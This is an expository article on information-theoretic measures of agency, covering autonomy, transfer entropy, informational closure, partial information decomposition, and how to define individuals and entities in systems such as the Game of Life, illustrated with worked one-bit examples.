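# Information-theoretic measures of autonomy and semantic information

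## What the measures ask, and the information theory behind them

Researchers compute information-theoretic measures of agency from the statistics of a system and its surroundings to describe how far the system governs itself, what it uses its knowledge for, or how much it could change. The measures come mostly from artificial life, robotics and nonequilibrium physics, which studies systems that a flow of energy keeps from reaching equilibrium. They are meant for cases in which nobody can say beforehand what the system's goals are.

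Biologists, engineers and programmers often want to know how much of an agent a bacterium, a robot or a piece of software is. The usual approach in economics and statistics is to specify a goal as a utility function and count information as meaningful if it raises the score. For a trader who wants money, news of tomorrow's share prices is meaningful in this sense. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, object that such information has meaning for the scientist who assigned the goal, but perhaps none for the system itself.

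If we don't start from a goal, the question of how much of an agent a system is becomes several questions. Does the system's own state determine what it does next, or do its surroundings? Does it use information about those surroundings to keep existing? How much information does a given task require? How much could the system control if it acted freely?

A system can score high on one of these measures and at or near zero on another. *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026), a theoretical paper, shows this for knowledge and control with some very small constructions. In one, an agent reads an n-bit secret perfectly at the start, but its actions have no effect, so it has full knowledge and no control. In another, the secret is hidden and the agent's actions set m unrelated bits, so it controls m bits but knows nothing about the secret. In a third, the agent overwrites a target with a constant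 and remembers only that it did so, which leaves it certain of the target's final value but ignorant of the secret. Self-determination can also be high in a system that makes almost no use of information about its environment. A rock's present state is an excellent guide to its next one, but Kolchinsky and Wolpert point out that swapping rocks between fields would hardly change how fast they crumble, so any correlation between a rock and its field does almost nothing to preserve the rock.

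### The perception-action loop

All of these questions need a division of the world into two parts, the system X and its environment E, with states X_t and E_t at time t. Where the system has sensors and motors, the analyst can divide it further into a sensor reading S_t, a memory M_t and an action A_t. The parts form a cycle, the perception-action loop:

E_t → S_t → M_t → A_t → E_{t+1} → S_{t+1} → …

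Chen and Prokopenko (2024), in *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality*, describe one turn of the loop as four mappings. The environment sets the sensor reading. The reading and the previous memory M_{t-1} together set the new memory. A policy turns memory into action. The action and the environment's current state together produce its next state. Any of the four mappings may be noisy, so each is a probability distribution over outcomes. The first and last describe the agent's body, meaning what its sensors can register and what its motors can move. The simplest agents have no memory, so their actions depend only on the current reading.

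### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy is the average uncertainty about a variable before anyone looks at it:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The sum runs over the possible values x, and entropy is measured in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.469 bits, and a two-headed coin has none. The shorthand h(p) means the entropy of a two-way choice with probabilities p and 1 − p, so h(0.1) = 0.469.

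The conditional entropy H(E | X) is the uncertainty about E that remains, on average, for an observer who has seen X. Mutual information is the difference that seeing X made:

I(X; E) = H(E) − H(E | X)

Suppose food is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and a sensor reports the wrong side 10% of the time, whichever side the food is on. Before the reading, the uncertainty about the food's location is 1 bit. After a reading of "left", the food is on the left with probability 0.9, so h(0.1) = 0.469 bits of uncertainty remain. A reading of "right" leaves the same amount. The sensor reading therefore carries 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits of information about the food's location. MacKay (2003), a standard textbook, uses the same channel to model a disk drive that flips one stored bit in ten.

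Readings that are right nine times in ten carry less than 0.9 bits each, because the receiver does not know which ones are wrong. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the founding paper of the field, gives the example of a line that sends 1,000 binary symbols a second and garbles 1% of them. Uncertainty about which symbols are wrong reduces the information by 0.081 bits per symbol, so the true rate is 919 bits a second, not the 990 found by subtracting the ten expected errors. A line so noisy that its output is unrelated to its input conveys no information, even though half the symbols are still right by luck, since the receiver could do as well by tossing a coin.

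Mutual information is symmetric, meaning I(X; E) = I(E; X). The sensor carries as much information about the food's position as the position carries about the sensor, so we can't tell from the value 0.531 which one drives the other.

### Conditioning and transfer entropy

An agent rarely starts from nothing, and often the interesting quantity is what a variable adds to what an observer already has. This is conditional mutual information:

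I(E; S | M) = H(E | M) − H(E | S, M)

The conditional mutual information between sensor and environment, given memory, is the information the sensor gives about the environment to someone who already knows the contents of memory. If memory holds an exact copy of the sensor reading, the reading still carries 0.531 bits about the environment but adds none to what memory already provides.

Transfer entropy applies the same idea across time. From environment to system it is

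T_{E→X} = I(X_{t+1}; E_t | X_t)

which is how much the environment's present state adds to a prediction of the system's next state, once the predictor has the system's own present state. In the general version the predictor has several past states of the system, because with too few of them the analyst can mistake the system's own history for something that arrived from outside.

Schreiber's *Measuring Information Transfer* introduced transfer entropy in 2000 because time-lagged mutual information, the standard tool until then, could be misleading. Schreiber tested both measures on rows of simple chaotic equations in which each site influences only the next one along. With one kind of equation, the lagged mutual information was zero in both directions despite this influence, while transfer entropy was positive only in the direction of the influence. With another kind, at a certain coupling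 strength, the row settled into a pattern that repeated every two sites and every two steps. Mutual information was then one bit and transfer entropy was zero, although no site was producing or passing on new information.

Conditioning on Z removes information about X that Y and Z duplicate, but it also adds information that they provide only in combination. I(X; Y | Z) is therefore not simply the information X and Y share minus Z's contribution, as James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015) show in *Information Flows?*. In the notation used here, suppose the environment tosses a fresh fair coin E_t at every step, and the system's next state is 1 if X_t and E_t differ and 0 if they agree. Neither E_t nor X_t alone gives any information about X_{t+1}, but together they determine it. The pair therefore provides 1 bit that neither provides by itself, which is called synergy. The transfer entropy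 from E to X is 1 bit, which could be misread as showing that the environment alone determines the system. But I(X_{t+1}; X_t | E_t) is also 1 bit, which could be misread as showing that the system alone determines itself. Adding the two gives 2 bits about a state that can hold only 1.

The opposite error is also possible. When two independent coins together fully determine a third variable by the same rule, the transfer entropy from each coin to that variable is zero.

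### Observation and intervention

Everything so far describes what an observer can predict, but one thing can predict another without influencing it. For example, sunset causes certain flowers to close their petals and, a little later, prompts a bird to roost. An observer who sees the petals close can predict that the bird will soon roost, but taping the petals open would not stop it from roosting.

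Suppose, in a version with coins, that a hidden fair coin C_t sets E_t at once and X_{t+1} one step later. The system's present state was set by an earlier toss and is independent of the new one, so T_{E→X} is one bit. If an experimenter instead sets E_t by hand, the system still follows the hidden coin, and the information from E_t to X_{t+1} falls to zero. Schreiber acknowledged that a hidden common cause could also produce transfer entropy in real data. In recordings from a sleeping patient with sleep apnoea, transfer entropy was larger from heart rate to breathing than in the other direction, but both signals might have been responding to a common trigger.

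Lizier and Prokopenko (2008), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, separate two quantities that earlier work had tended to conflate: how much knowing the source helps to predict the target, and how much changing the source would alter the target. Transfer entropy measures the first. For the second they use Ay and Polani's information flow, in which the analyst sets the source's values instead of observing them. They compared the two measures on a cellular automaton, a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1 and update by a fixed rule from their own state and their neighbours'. For influence travelling one cell to the right, transfer entropy averaged 0.080 bits, or 0.193 when they also conditioned on the other neighbour, while information flow was 0.523 bits. In the regular background of the pattern, each cell's own past already predicts its next state, so knowing the neighbour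 adds almost nothing to the prediction, even though changing the neighbour would change the cell. Transfer entropy can therefore understate causal influence, as well as indicate influence where there is none.

A hidden common cause can also distort the apparent timing of a real causal link. *Towards a robust approach to infer causality in molecular systems* (2025) describes a simulated system in which transfer entropy indicated a one-way influence from one variable to another. Setting the first variable directly did affect the second, but on much shorter timescales than transfer entropy had indicated. At longer lags, an unobserved third variable was driving both.

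Intervening on a real system is often impossible. Sometimes the analyst knows the rules of the system well enough to work out what an intervention would do. Failing that, if the common cause C is observable and accounts for all of the misleading correlation, the analyst can correct for it:

p(x | do(e)) = Σ p(x | e, c) p(c)

Here do(e) means that someone sets E to the value e, and the sum runs over the values c of the common cause. The correction works only if every relevant combination of e and c appears in the data. It fails in the coin example because E always equals C in the records. Similarly, watching the birds for longer would not produce an evening when the petals stayed open after dark, so someone would have to tape them open.

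The measures of agency use two kinds of intervention. In the first, researchers set a variable, typically the agent's actions, and observe the sensors. In the second, they scramble the correlation between system and environment but leave each otherwise unchanged. In Kolchinsky and Wolpert's example, birds remember where they have hidden food. If the birds are moved to randomly chosen forests, their memories no longer match the hiding places, so more birds starve.

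### Where the programme came from

Shannon's theory was about telephone and telegraph lines, which have to carry whatever message someone chooses to send. He set meaning aside in the second paragraph of his paper, on the ground that the "semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem." As a result, Weaver noted in *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver’s Introduction*, a message heavy with meaning and a piece of pure nonsense can contain exactly the same amount of information. Ignoring meaning is a strength for an engineer, but it leaves out the main thing for anyone who wants to know what a bacterium's information does for it.

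Two older lines of thought imply that a living system's standard of success is its own continued existence, so no observer has to supply one. In the 1950s W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and early cyberneticist, argued that an organism has essential variables, such as body temperature and blood sugar, which must stay within bounds if it is to live. He defined adaptive behaviour as behaviour that keeps them there. In the 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described living things as autopoietic, meaning that they continually produce the parts and the boundary that make them up. *The Physics of Life* (Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues, 2025), a recent statement of the programme, takes the same position, arguing that viability arises from the dynamics of a system coupled to its environment rather than from a utility function imposed from outside.

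Another theory bases meaning on evolution. Under this theory, a small dark spot in a frog's visual field means "fly" because snapping at such spots fed the frog's ancestors. Kolchinsky and Wolpert don't use this approach because it would not cover robots or protocells that have no history of natural selection, and because it makes meaning depend on a system's past, while they want a theory of what the system does now.

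It is unclear how far the newer measures escape the observer's choices, because somebody still has to draw the line between X and E, pick a timescale, and decide what counts as continuing to exist.

### Which measure suits which question

| Question | Measure | Part of the loop | What the researcher must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the system determine its own next state? | Conditional and unconditional autonomy | X_t to X_{t+1}, with or without knowledge of E | Records of system and environment over time |
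| Does it use information to stay in existence? | Semantic information | The correlation between X and E, and its effect on later survival | A viability function and a way to scramble the correlation |
| How much information does a task need? | Relevant information | E_t to A_t | A task and a level of performance |
| How much could it control? | Empowerment | A_t to later sensor readings | The probabilities with which actions lead to readings |

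Unlike the other measures, relevant information requires a task. It belongs with them because it is also an amount of information, the least that an agent must take in to perform at the chosen level. Empowerment needs no task. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, stress that it describes what an agent could do to its own later sensor readings, whether or not it ever does it. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) defines empowerment alongside plasticity, which measures the reverse influence, from observations to actions.

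A roboticist who wants lively behaviour from a robot with no assigned task can use predictive information, the mutual information between past and future sensor readings. It is zero both when the readings never change and when they are pure noise, so raising it favours behaviour that is varied but still predictable. A researcher who has a candidate goal in mind may do better with a utility-based measure such as maximum entropy goal-directedness, which measures how much assuming that goal improves predictions of the behaviour.

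## Measuring how far a system determines its own next state

A system governs itself if its present state determines what it does next, but a correlation between successive states isn't enough to establish this. If a street lamp with a light sensor is off at noon, it will almost certainly be off a minute later, but the sun causes both states. Bertschinger, Olbrich, Ay and Jost (2008), in *Autonomy*, proposed a measure that first subtracts whatever the surroundings can explain, then attributes part of the remainder to the system. They called the proposal tentative and were surprised that so few others existed, since many disciplines treat autonomy as a basic concept.

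### Conditional autonomy

Their measure, conditional autonomy, is a difference between two uncertainties:

Aut = H(X_{t+1} | E_t, E_{t−1}, …) − H(X_{t+1} | X_t, E_t, E_{t−1}, …)

The first term is the uncertainty about the system's next state for an observer who has watched only the environment. If it is zero, the environment determines what the system does. If it is above zero, the system has what Bertschinger and colleagues call non-heteronomy (heteronomy is government from outside). Biehl (2017), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, defines action in a similar way. An entity acts when its next step could have been different in the same surroundings, so no one could tell from the surroundings alone which step it would take.

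A system that behaves at random also passes this test, although we would not say that a tossed coin governs itself. To remove this noise, the measure subtracts a second term, the uncertainty that remains once the observer also knows the system's present state. The difference is self-determination, the part of the next state that the environment does not determine but the system's own state does.

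Suppose a one-bit system ignores its environment and keeps its state, except that it flips at random with probability 0.1 at each step. An observer who knows only the environment has 1 bit of uncertainty about the next state. An observer who also knows the present state has 0.469 bits. Aut is the difference, 0.531 bits. Without the flips, Aut would be 1 bit.

Aut is the conditional mutual information I(X_{t+1}; X_t | E history), and its value can depend on how much history the analyst includes. Suppose the environment tosses a fair coin at each step and the system stores the two latest results, so one result carries over to the next step. If the analyst conditions only on the latest toss, the carried-over result counts as the system's own contribution, and Aut is 1 bit. If the analyst conditions on the last two tosses, Aut is zero. The research report *Autonomy* (Bertschinger, 2009) describes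 a close relationship between autonomy and memory, but the coin example shows that some of this memory may be a record of the environment.

Using longer histories also requires more data. A one-bit environment has 1,024 possible histories of ten steps. If each history occurs only once in the records, a simple estimate of both entropies is zero, and so is the estimate of Aut, whatever the system is like. *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* (Albantakis, 2021), which compares many candidate measures, reduces the amount of data needed by using the states of an agent's sensors in place of the environment. The environment affects the agents in that study only through their sensors.

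### Five one-bit systems

Unconditional autonomy leaves the environment out:

Aut* = I(X_{t+1}; X_t)

The table compares the two kinds of autonomy in some of the smallest possible systems. In the first four rows, the environment is a new fair coin toss at every step. In the last row, it alternates between 0 and 1 and is equally likely to start on either. XOR, the rule from the earlier synergy example, gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they agree. All values are in bits.

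| System | Next state | Aut | Aut* | I(X_{t+1}; E_t) | Transfer entropy from E to X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its state | X_t | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Copies a random environment | E_t | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Combines its state with a random environment | X_t XOR E_t | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Flips its own coin | Fresh toss | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mirrors an alternating environment | E_t | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

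The system that keeps its state scores the maximum for autonomy on both measures, even though it does nothing else. Its score of 1 bit depends on its starting state varying from run to run. If it were in state 1 in every record, all four values would be zero, because there would be no uncertainty about its next state to remove.

The second and fifth systems both simply copy the environment. Aut is zero for both, as it should be for a system that only copies. But Aut* rises from 0 to 1 when the environment becomes predictable, even though the system's rule stays the same. In the predictable environment, a 0 is always followed by a 1, so the copy's present state predicts its next one.

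A relation between the four columns holds in every row:

Aut* + transfer entropy = Aut + I(X_{t+1}; E_t)

For the XOR system this is 0 + 1 = 1 + 0, and for the mirror it is 1 + 0 = 0 + 1. Each side equals I(X_{t+1}; X_t, E_t), the information that system and environment together give about the next state. In *The Information Theory of Individuality*, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) use these terms to look for biological individuals, and describe the two sides as two ways of attributing this information to the system and the environment. The left side, which they call genomic determination, attributes to the system everything its own state can predict, and to the environment only what it adds. The right side, which they call environmental determination, reverses the roles.

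### Choosing between the two measures

Bertschinger and colleagues recommend Aut when the system can't influence its environment and the system and environment don't act in synergy. The street lamp meets both conditions. It has no effect on the sun, so the analyst can attribute all the information they share to the sun. An earlier working paper by Ay, Bertschinger and colleagues gave only the first condition in its abstract, and the published version added the second.

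Aut* is recommended instead of Aut when the system has full control over its environment. For example, suppose someone writes each day's schedule on a whiteboard and always keeps to it. An observer who has read the whiteboard can predict everything this person will do, so Aut is zero. But the schedule came from the person, so conditioning on it removes the influence the analyst wants to measure.

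Most organisms and robots are somewhere in between, influencing their surroundings and responding to them. The analyst then can't tell from the records which side produced a correlation. The last row of the table could come from at least three different arrangements:

- The environment alternates by itself, and the system copies it.
- The system alternates by itself, and the environment copies it.
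- Each alternates by itself, and the two have always been out of phase.

In all three, X_t is always the opposite of E_t, so all three produce identical records and identical values in the table.

The third arrangement also shows a gap in the recommendation. The system does not influence its environment and there is no synergy, so the analyst should use Aut. But Aut is zero because the environment happens to be synchronized with the system, even though the system runs entirely by itself.

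### The causal version

If the analyst knows the interaction structure (which variables influence which, and how), a causal version of the measure removes this ambiguity by replacing the system's observed state with one set from outside. As Albantakis explains, the causal version of Aut* draws this state at random, with the same frequencies as in the records, and measures how much information it gives about the next state. The analyst can calculate the result from the interaction structure or, if they can intervene on the system, estimate it by experiment.

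Suppose someone flips the system's bit. If the system copies the environment, the change is gone at the next step, so causal Aut* is 0. If the system alternates by itself, it keeps alternating from the new value, so causal Aut* is 1 bit, whether the environment follows the system or changes independently.

The result still depends on how often the experimenter sets each state. For example, suppose a two-state system keeps its state perfectly but is in state 1 only a tenth of the time. Causal Aut* is 0.469 bits if the experimenter sets the states as often as they normally occur, and 1 bit if the experimenter sets them equally often. The first value describes how much the system determines itself in normal operation. The second, called effective information, describes what its internal wiring can do, including in states it rarely or never enters. Albantakis uses equal frequencies to remove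 any dependence on the environment's dynamics.

Neither procedure helps with synergy. The XOR system works like a lamp with a push button, where each press switches the lamp between on and off. X_t is whether the lamp is on, and E_t is whether someone presses the button. If someone presses it at half the steps, at random, Aut is 1 bit and Aut* is zero, as in the table.

An experimenter who sets the lamp and presses the button at random gets the same numbers, because the lamp's state and the button presses were already independent. The mechanism is completely known, but the numbers still support conflicting answers about whether the lamp determines itself. Bertschinger and colleagues conclude that in such cases causation can't be attributed to the system or the environment alone. A better experiment wouldn't solve this, because the problem is with the question.

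### Informational closure and models of the environment

A system is informationally closed when knowing the environment's state doesn't improve a prediction of the system's next state from its current one, so that the transfer entropy from E to X is zero. Closure is trivial if the system and environment are independent, as with the system that keeps its state. The mirror's closure is nontrivial because its state carries information about the environment and predicts everything the environment will do to it. Krakauer and colleagues stress that the environment can still causally influence a closed system, as long as the system's own state already predicts that influence.

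Non-trivial informational closure, or NTIC, is the difference between the two kinds of autonomy:

NTIC = Aut* − Aut = I(X_{t+1}; E_t) − transfer entropy

The measure is 1 bit for the mirror, −1 bit for the XOR system and zero for the other three. Krakauer and colleagues suggest using it for colonies and expect it to be high when individual and environment enter into complex synergistic relationships, but under their own formula synergy lowers the value. Albantakis notes that it can be negative when system and environment jointly determine the next state.

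A high NTIC doesn't guarantee closure either. Suppose the environment consists of a clock that cycles through eight positions and a coin that is tossed at each step, and the system copies both. The clock contributes 3 bits to Aut* and Aut is zero, so NTIC is 3 bits. But the system receives 1 bit of new information from the coin at every step. Albantakis therefore treats NTIC as a complement to transfer entropy, not a replacement for it.

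NTIC is meant to measure how well a system models its environment without requiring anyone to find a model inside it. Biehl and Kanai (2020), in *Non-trivial informational closure of a Bayesian hyperparameter*, examine this idea using a system with an explicit model, a statistical learner that estimates the probabilities behind a stream of random data. Such a learner can't be fully closed. If it estimates a coin's bias by counting heads and tails, each toss changes its counts in a way it can't predict, so information keeps flowing in however good its estimate becomes. Complete closure therefore depends on a predictable environment as well as a good model.

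A system might also become closed by keeping the environment's influence away. Masumori and Ikegami (2023) report in *Spiking neural networks produce informational closure by stimulus avoidance* that avoiding stimuli helped informational closure emerge in simulated networks of neurons that communicate by brief pulses. Transfer entropy alone doesn't distinguish a network that has learned to predict its input from one that has learned to get rid of it.

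Albantakis asks whether a system that models its environment should count as more or less autonomous, but leaves the question open. Aut subtracts anything the system shares with its environment, so the model does not add to the system's score. Aut* counts the model in full.

The street lamp and a hamster, which is active at night, both change state at dusk. An analyst who knows the time of day can therefore predict either one, and Aut is low for both. If both are kept in constant darkness for a week, the lamp stays on, but the hamster still wakes roughly once a day because it has an internal clock. The clock is a model of the environment, but it is also part of the hamster, and changing it would change when the hamster next woke. So there is a good case for counting a model towards autonomy when it drives the system's behaviour. Neither Aut nor Aut* shows whether it does, since both are calculated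 from records in which the model matches the environment. The causal version of Aut* comes closer to showing this, because the intervention makes the two differ.

### Separating what is shared from what is joint

The trouble with both measures is that each combines two different kinds of information. Partial information decomposition, a family of methods that researchers have developed since about 2010, splits the total information about the next state into four parts. One part is unique to the system and another is unique to the environment. A redundant part is available from either of them, and a synergistic part is available only from the two together. Each of the four columns in the table is then a sum:

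| Quantity | Parts it contains |
|---|---|
| Aut | Unique to the system + synergistic |
| Aut* | Unique to the system + redundant |
| I(X_{t+1}; E_t) | Unique to the environment + redundant |
| Transfer entropy from E to X | Unique to the environment + synergistic |

NTIC is therefore redundancy minus synergy, so it can be negative. A value near zero could come from a system with neither or from one with large and equal amounts of both.

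In four of the five one-bit systems, the one bit of information falls entirely into one part. It is unique to the system when the system keeps its state, unique to the environment when the system copies a random environment, synergistic for XOR, and redundant for the mirror. The fifth system, the coin-flipper, has no information to split.

Other systems combine unique and synergistic information. If someone presses the lamp's button at only one step in ten, 0.531 bits are unique to the lamp and 0.469 bits are synergistic. Aut is 1 bit, as it was with more frequent presses, but the decomposition shows that the lamp now mostly carries its own state forward.

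Krakauer and colleagues write that such a decomposition would resolve the ambiguity between the two ways of dividing credit, and Albantakis also suggests it for separating the environment's contribution from the system's. One obstacle is that the four sums don't determine the four parts, because any one of the sums follows from the other three. In the cases above, the parts are determined only because none of them can be negative.

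Aut and Aut* do not always determine the amounts of redundancy and synergy. Suppose a fire will be burning at the next step if and only if it is burning now and has air. If it starts out burning half the time and, independently, has air half the time, Aut is 0.5 bits and Aut* is 0.311 bits. These values are consistent with no redundancy and 0.189 bits of synergy, but also with 0.311 bits of redundancy and 0.5 bits of synergy. To choose between them, the analyst needs a further definition of what it means for two sources to share information, and researchers have proposed several.

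The second obstacle is that a decomposition of observed data doesn't show where redundant information came from. All three arrangements that could produce the mirror's records have 1 bit of redundancy, so telling them apart still requires an intervention or knowledge of the interaction structure.

### Autonomy from prediction errors

These entropies are easiest to compute when a system has few distinct states. For continuous measurements such as speeds or voltages, *Measuring autonomy by multivariate autoregressive modelling* (Seth, 2007) introduced a measure of autonomy based on Granger causality, a method from economics. One variable Granger-causes another if its past improves a prediction of the other variable beyond what that variable's own past allows. Seth reverses the roles, calling a system G-autonomous if its own past improves a prediction of its future beyond what the past of the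 external variables allows.

The analyst fits two linear regressions for the system's next state, one using only the environment's past and the other using the system's past as well. In the usual form of such measures, the score compares the variances of the two sets of prediction errors:

G-autonomy = ln(error variance without the system's past / error variance with it)

If the system's past doesn't reduce the error variance, the ratio is 1 and the score is zero. If it halves the variance, the score is ln 2, or about 0.69.

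Barnett, Barrett and Seth, in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables*, proved that the two approaches measure the same thing when the variables are normally distributed. By the same reasoning, G-autonomy is conditional autonomy on a different scale, except that it uses several of the system's past states instead of only the present one. A G-autonomy of 0.69 corresponds to half a bit of conditional autonomy. For systems made up of several variables, Barrett, Barnett and Seth (2010) extended Granger causality to groups of variables and suggested reformulating G-autonomy to match.

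Because G-autonomy relies on linear regression, it can miss nonlinear dependence. In the push-button lamp, neither the lamp's past states nor the presses have any linear correlation with its next state, so G-autonomy is zero, while Aut is 1 bit.

In *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality*, Seth (2010) tested G-autonomy on a simulation of predators and prey and found that evolutionary adaptation increased it. This result is reasonable if adapted animals rely more on their own internal states and less on immediate reactions. But the test only checks the measure against intuition, since there was no independent measure of the animals' autonomy. G-autonomy also doesn't distinguish a system that governs itself from one that changes slowly, because a slowly changing system's past predicts its future well.

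### Systems that move

So far the analyst has known which variables belong to the system. Bertschinger and colleagues at first took this "seemingly innocent" distinction between system and environment for granted, but later questioned it. To explore the problem, they tried their measure on gliders in the Game of Life, on an agent that changes its position, and on the tessellation automaton. The automaton is a 1974 computer model of autopoiesis by Varela, Maturana and Uribe, in which particles on a grid form a closed boundary and repair it.

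The Game of Life is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, that update according to a fixed rule. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that cycles through four phases, moving one cell diagonally each cycle. The same cells can look controlled from outside or entirely self-determined, depending on how the analyst defines the system. If the system is a fixed block of cells, a glider that flies into the empty block counts as information from the environment, because the block's own earlier state could not predict it. If the system is the glider, wherever it is, its present phase completely determines its next one. In empty surroundings and with a random starting phase, Aut and Aut* are then both 2 bits and the transfer entropy is zero.

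*Proto-Cognitive Bases of Agency* (2025) returns to the Game of Life with a similar pair of measures. One measures how far the environment leaves a system's behaviour open, and the other measures how far the system itself determines that behaviour. Biehl objects to the more basic assumption that an agent is a fixed set of variables. A glider occupies different cells at different times, and under other starting conditions it might take another path or not exist. Biehl therefore proposes defining agents as patterns that extend through space and time.

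## Deciding where the system ends and its environment begins

The glider's score depended on whether the boundary moved with it. The boundary can be hard to place even for living things. Krakauer and colleagues point out that a human body holds about 30 trillion human cells and 37 trillion microbes, and that until recently biologists usually did not count the microbes as part of the individual. They want a procedure that visitors to another planet could use to find individuals from measurements alone, while knowing little about what life there is like.

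### Searching for the best self-predictor

The procedure starts from a list of variables measured over time, such as chemical concentrations or population sizes. The analyst assigns some to the system and the rest to the environment, then checks how well the system's present state predicts its next one. The better the prediction, the more the system counts as an individual. Individuals can contain other individuals, as a body contains cells.

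The 2020 version of the theory has three kinds of individuality. Their scores are all quantities from the previous section under new names:

- Organismal individuality is Aut*, or I(X_{t+1}; X_t). It should pick out well-adapted organisms, which carry forward both private information and information they share with their environment.
- Colonial individuality is Aut, or I(X_{t+1}; X_t | E_t). It should pick out systems such as microbes, which share little information with their environment and regulate themselves by constantly interacting with it.
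- Environmentally determined individuality is the transfer entropy from environment to system, or I(X_{t+1}; E_t | X_t). It should pick out structures that their surroundings create, such as the vortices that temperature differences produce in a fluid.

Other things also get high scores. The push-button lamp has the highest colonial score possible for a one-bit system, and a system that copies random coin tosses has the highest environmental score. In the 2014 version, Krakauer and colleagues took high transfer entropy as a sign that the analyst had chosen the wrong unit. That interpretation seems to fit the coin-copying system better.

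The kind of individuality a system shows also depends on its environment. Krakauer and colleagues calculated the scores for two coupled units with two states each, one as the system and the other as its environment. The environment's influence on the system appeared as transfer entropy when the environment was random, and as organismal individuality when the environment had a memory of its own.

To find a boundary, the analyst adds variables to the system step by step and keeps those that raise the score. For example, adding an animal's metabolism to its motor system should improve the prediction, but adding a second animal's limbs should not.

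The difficulty is that neither Aut nor Aut* ever falls when the system grows. If Z is the variable that the analyst is thinking of adding, then

I(X_{t+1}, Z_{t+1}; X_t, Z_t) ≥ I(X_{t+1}; X_t)

because the larger system gets credit for predicting Z as well as X. The second animal's limbs would therefore raise the score, since their present position is a good guide to their next one. Similarly, a glider with a random phase has an Aut* of 2 bits, and two distant gliders with independent phases have 4 bits between them, so a search for the highest score would merge them. No part of the grid can score higher than the whole grid. Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge that the two scores can't locate a precise boundary unless the analyst adds a cost for size.

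Transfer entropy from the environment to the system can rise or fall when the analyst enlarges the system. Suppose the system is a fish and the analyst adds its pond. The pond's influence on the fish is now internal, but the weather's influence on the pond now counts as external. The larger system is more closed only if the information flow that became internal exceeds the new flow from outside.

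The number of possible splits is another obstacle. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* (2023) notes that n variables can be split into a system and an environment in 2^n − 2 ways. Ten variables give 1,022 splits, and a 10-by-10 grid in the Game of Life gives more than 10^30.

### Agents as patterns in space and time

None of those splits follows a glider, because each assigns a cell to the system permanently or not at all. An analyst could instead identify gliders at each time step and then match them across steps. Biehl objects that this usually fails when gliders collide. If one glider comes out, such methods don't determine whether it is one of the originals or a new one.

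*Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns* (Biehl and Polani, 2017) avoids the matching by treating a glider's whole history as a single object. It defines a pattern as a set of cells at particular times, together with their values, so a pattern can include different cells at different steps. A trajectory is a complete history of the grid. The analyst counts some patterns as entities, and the definitions of action and perception work with almost any rule for choosing them.

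One such rule, which Biehl developed with Ikegami and Polani, is that every part of an entity must make the rest of it more probable. For a pattern x divided into parts x_1, …, x_k, the analyst calculates

log₂ [ p(x) / (p(x_1) × … × p(x_k)) ]

The measure is positive if the parts occur together more often than they would if they were independent. The pattern is an entity if the measure is positive for every way of dividing it into parts. Organisms should meet this criterion, because partial organisms are much rarer than whole ones. Soap bubbles also meet it, so not every entity is an agent. Checking every division of a large system is infeasible without approximations, and Biehl worked through examples with only two variables.

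Actions are hard to define in a world that runs on fixed rules, since an entity can't make anything happen that the rules would not have produced anyway. Biehl and Polani therefore compare what happened with what could have happened. An entity acts at time t if there is a second entity, in another possible trajectory, that meets three conditions:

- It occupies the same cells at time t.
- Everything outside those cells is the same at time t.
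- It differs from the first entity at time t+1.

Whether a glider crossing an empty grid acts depends on whether the analyst counts the dead cells in its 3-by-3 block as part of it. If the dead cells count, the glider acts, because a glider heading in another direction could fill the same block, with the same empty grid around it, and would look different one step later. This is true even though the glider's own state completely determines its path. If only the live cells count, the glider never acts, because any glider on exactly the same live cells would be the same glider.

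The analyst finds out what an entity perceives by keeping its past fixed and varying its surroundings. All surroundings that give the same probabilities for the entity's next state form one group, and each group is one perception. For example, if a glider includes every dead cell that touches one of its live cells, 24 other cells surround it, with 16.8 million possible arrangements. The definition excludes most of these because they destroy the glider. The rest fall into a few groups according to what the glider becomes next. The probabilities add up to one only if no two entities with the same past but different futures can occur in the same trajectory.

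In the perception-action loop, the agent occupies the same variables throughout, so each entity is simply one possible history of the agent's states. Perceptions then reduce to ordinary sensor readings, and actions are possible at time t if and only if

H(X_{t+1} | E_t) > 0

Entity actions are necessary and sufficient for non-heteronomy, the first ingredient of conditional autonomy. If an entity acts, two different next states are possible in the same environment, so an observer who knows only the environment is uncertain which will occur. If no entity acts, only one next state is possible in each environment, and the uncertainty is zero.

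This result uses only the environment's present state, so the system that stores the last two coin tosses counts as performing actions even though its environment has determined everything about it. Biehl and Polani mention a stricter version that would exclude this case by requiring the two environments to match for several steps. Random events also count as actions, but Biehl and Polani expect a good choice of entities, or a future definition of goals, to prevent these events from counting as the actions of agents.

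The result doesn't extend to gliders. In the loop, alternative agents can differ only in the values of their variables, but alternative gliders can also differ in which cells they occupy next. Biehl and Polani call the second kind of difference an extent action, and they had not yet found a way to express it in terms of information.

### How much the surroundings leave open

*Proto-Cognitive Bases of Agency* considers both whether there are alternatives and how many. Under-determination is high if the surroundings leave several next states open, and self-determination is high if the system's present state strongly favours one of them.

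The simplest example is a single cell in the Game of Life. At the next step it will be alive if it has three live neighbours, unchanged if it has two, and dead otherwise. Its eight neighbours have 256 possible arrangements, and the cell's next state depends on its current state only in the 28 with exactly two live cells.

The measures from the previous section give a similar result. If all the arrangements are equally likely, and the cell is equally likely to be alive or dead, Aut is 28/256, or 0.109 bits, and Aut* is 0.011 bits. A single cell determines very little of its own future. A glider in empty space, made of the same kind of cells, scores 2 bits on both measures.

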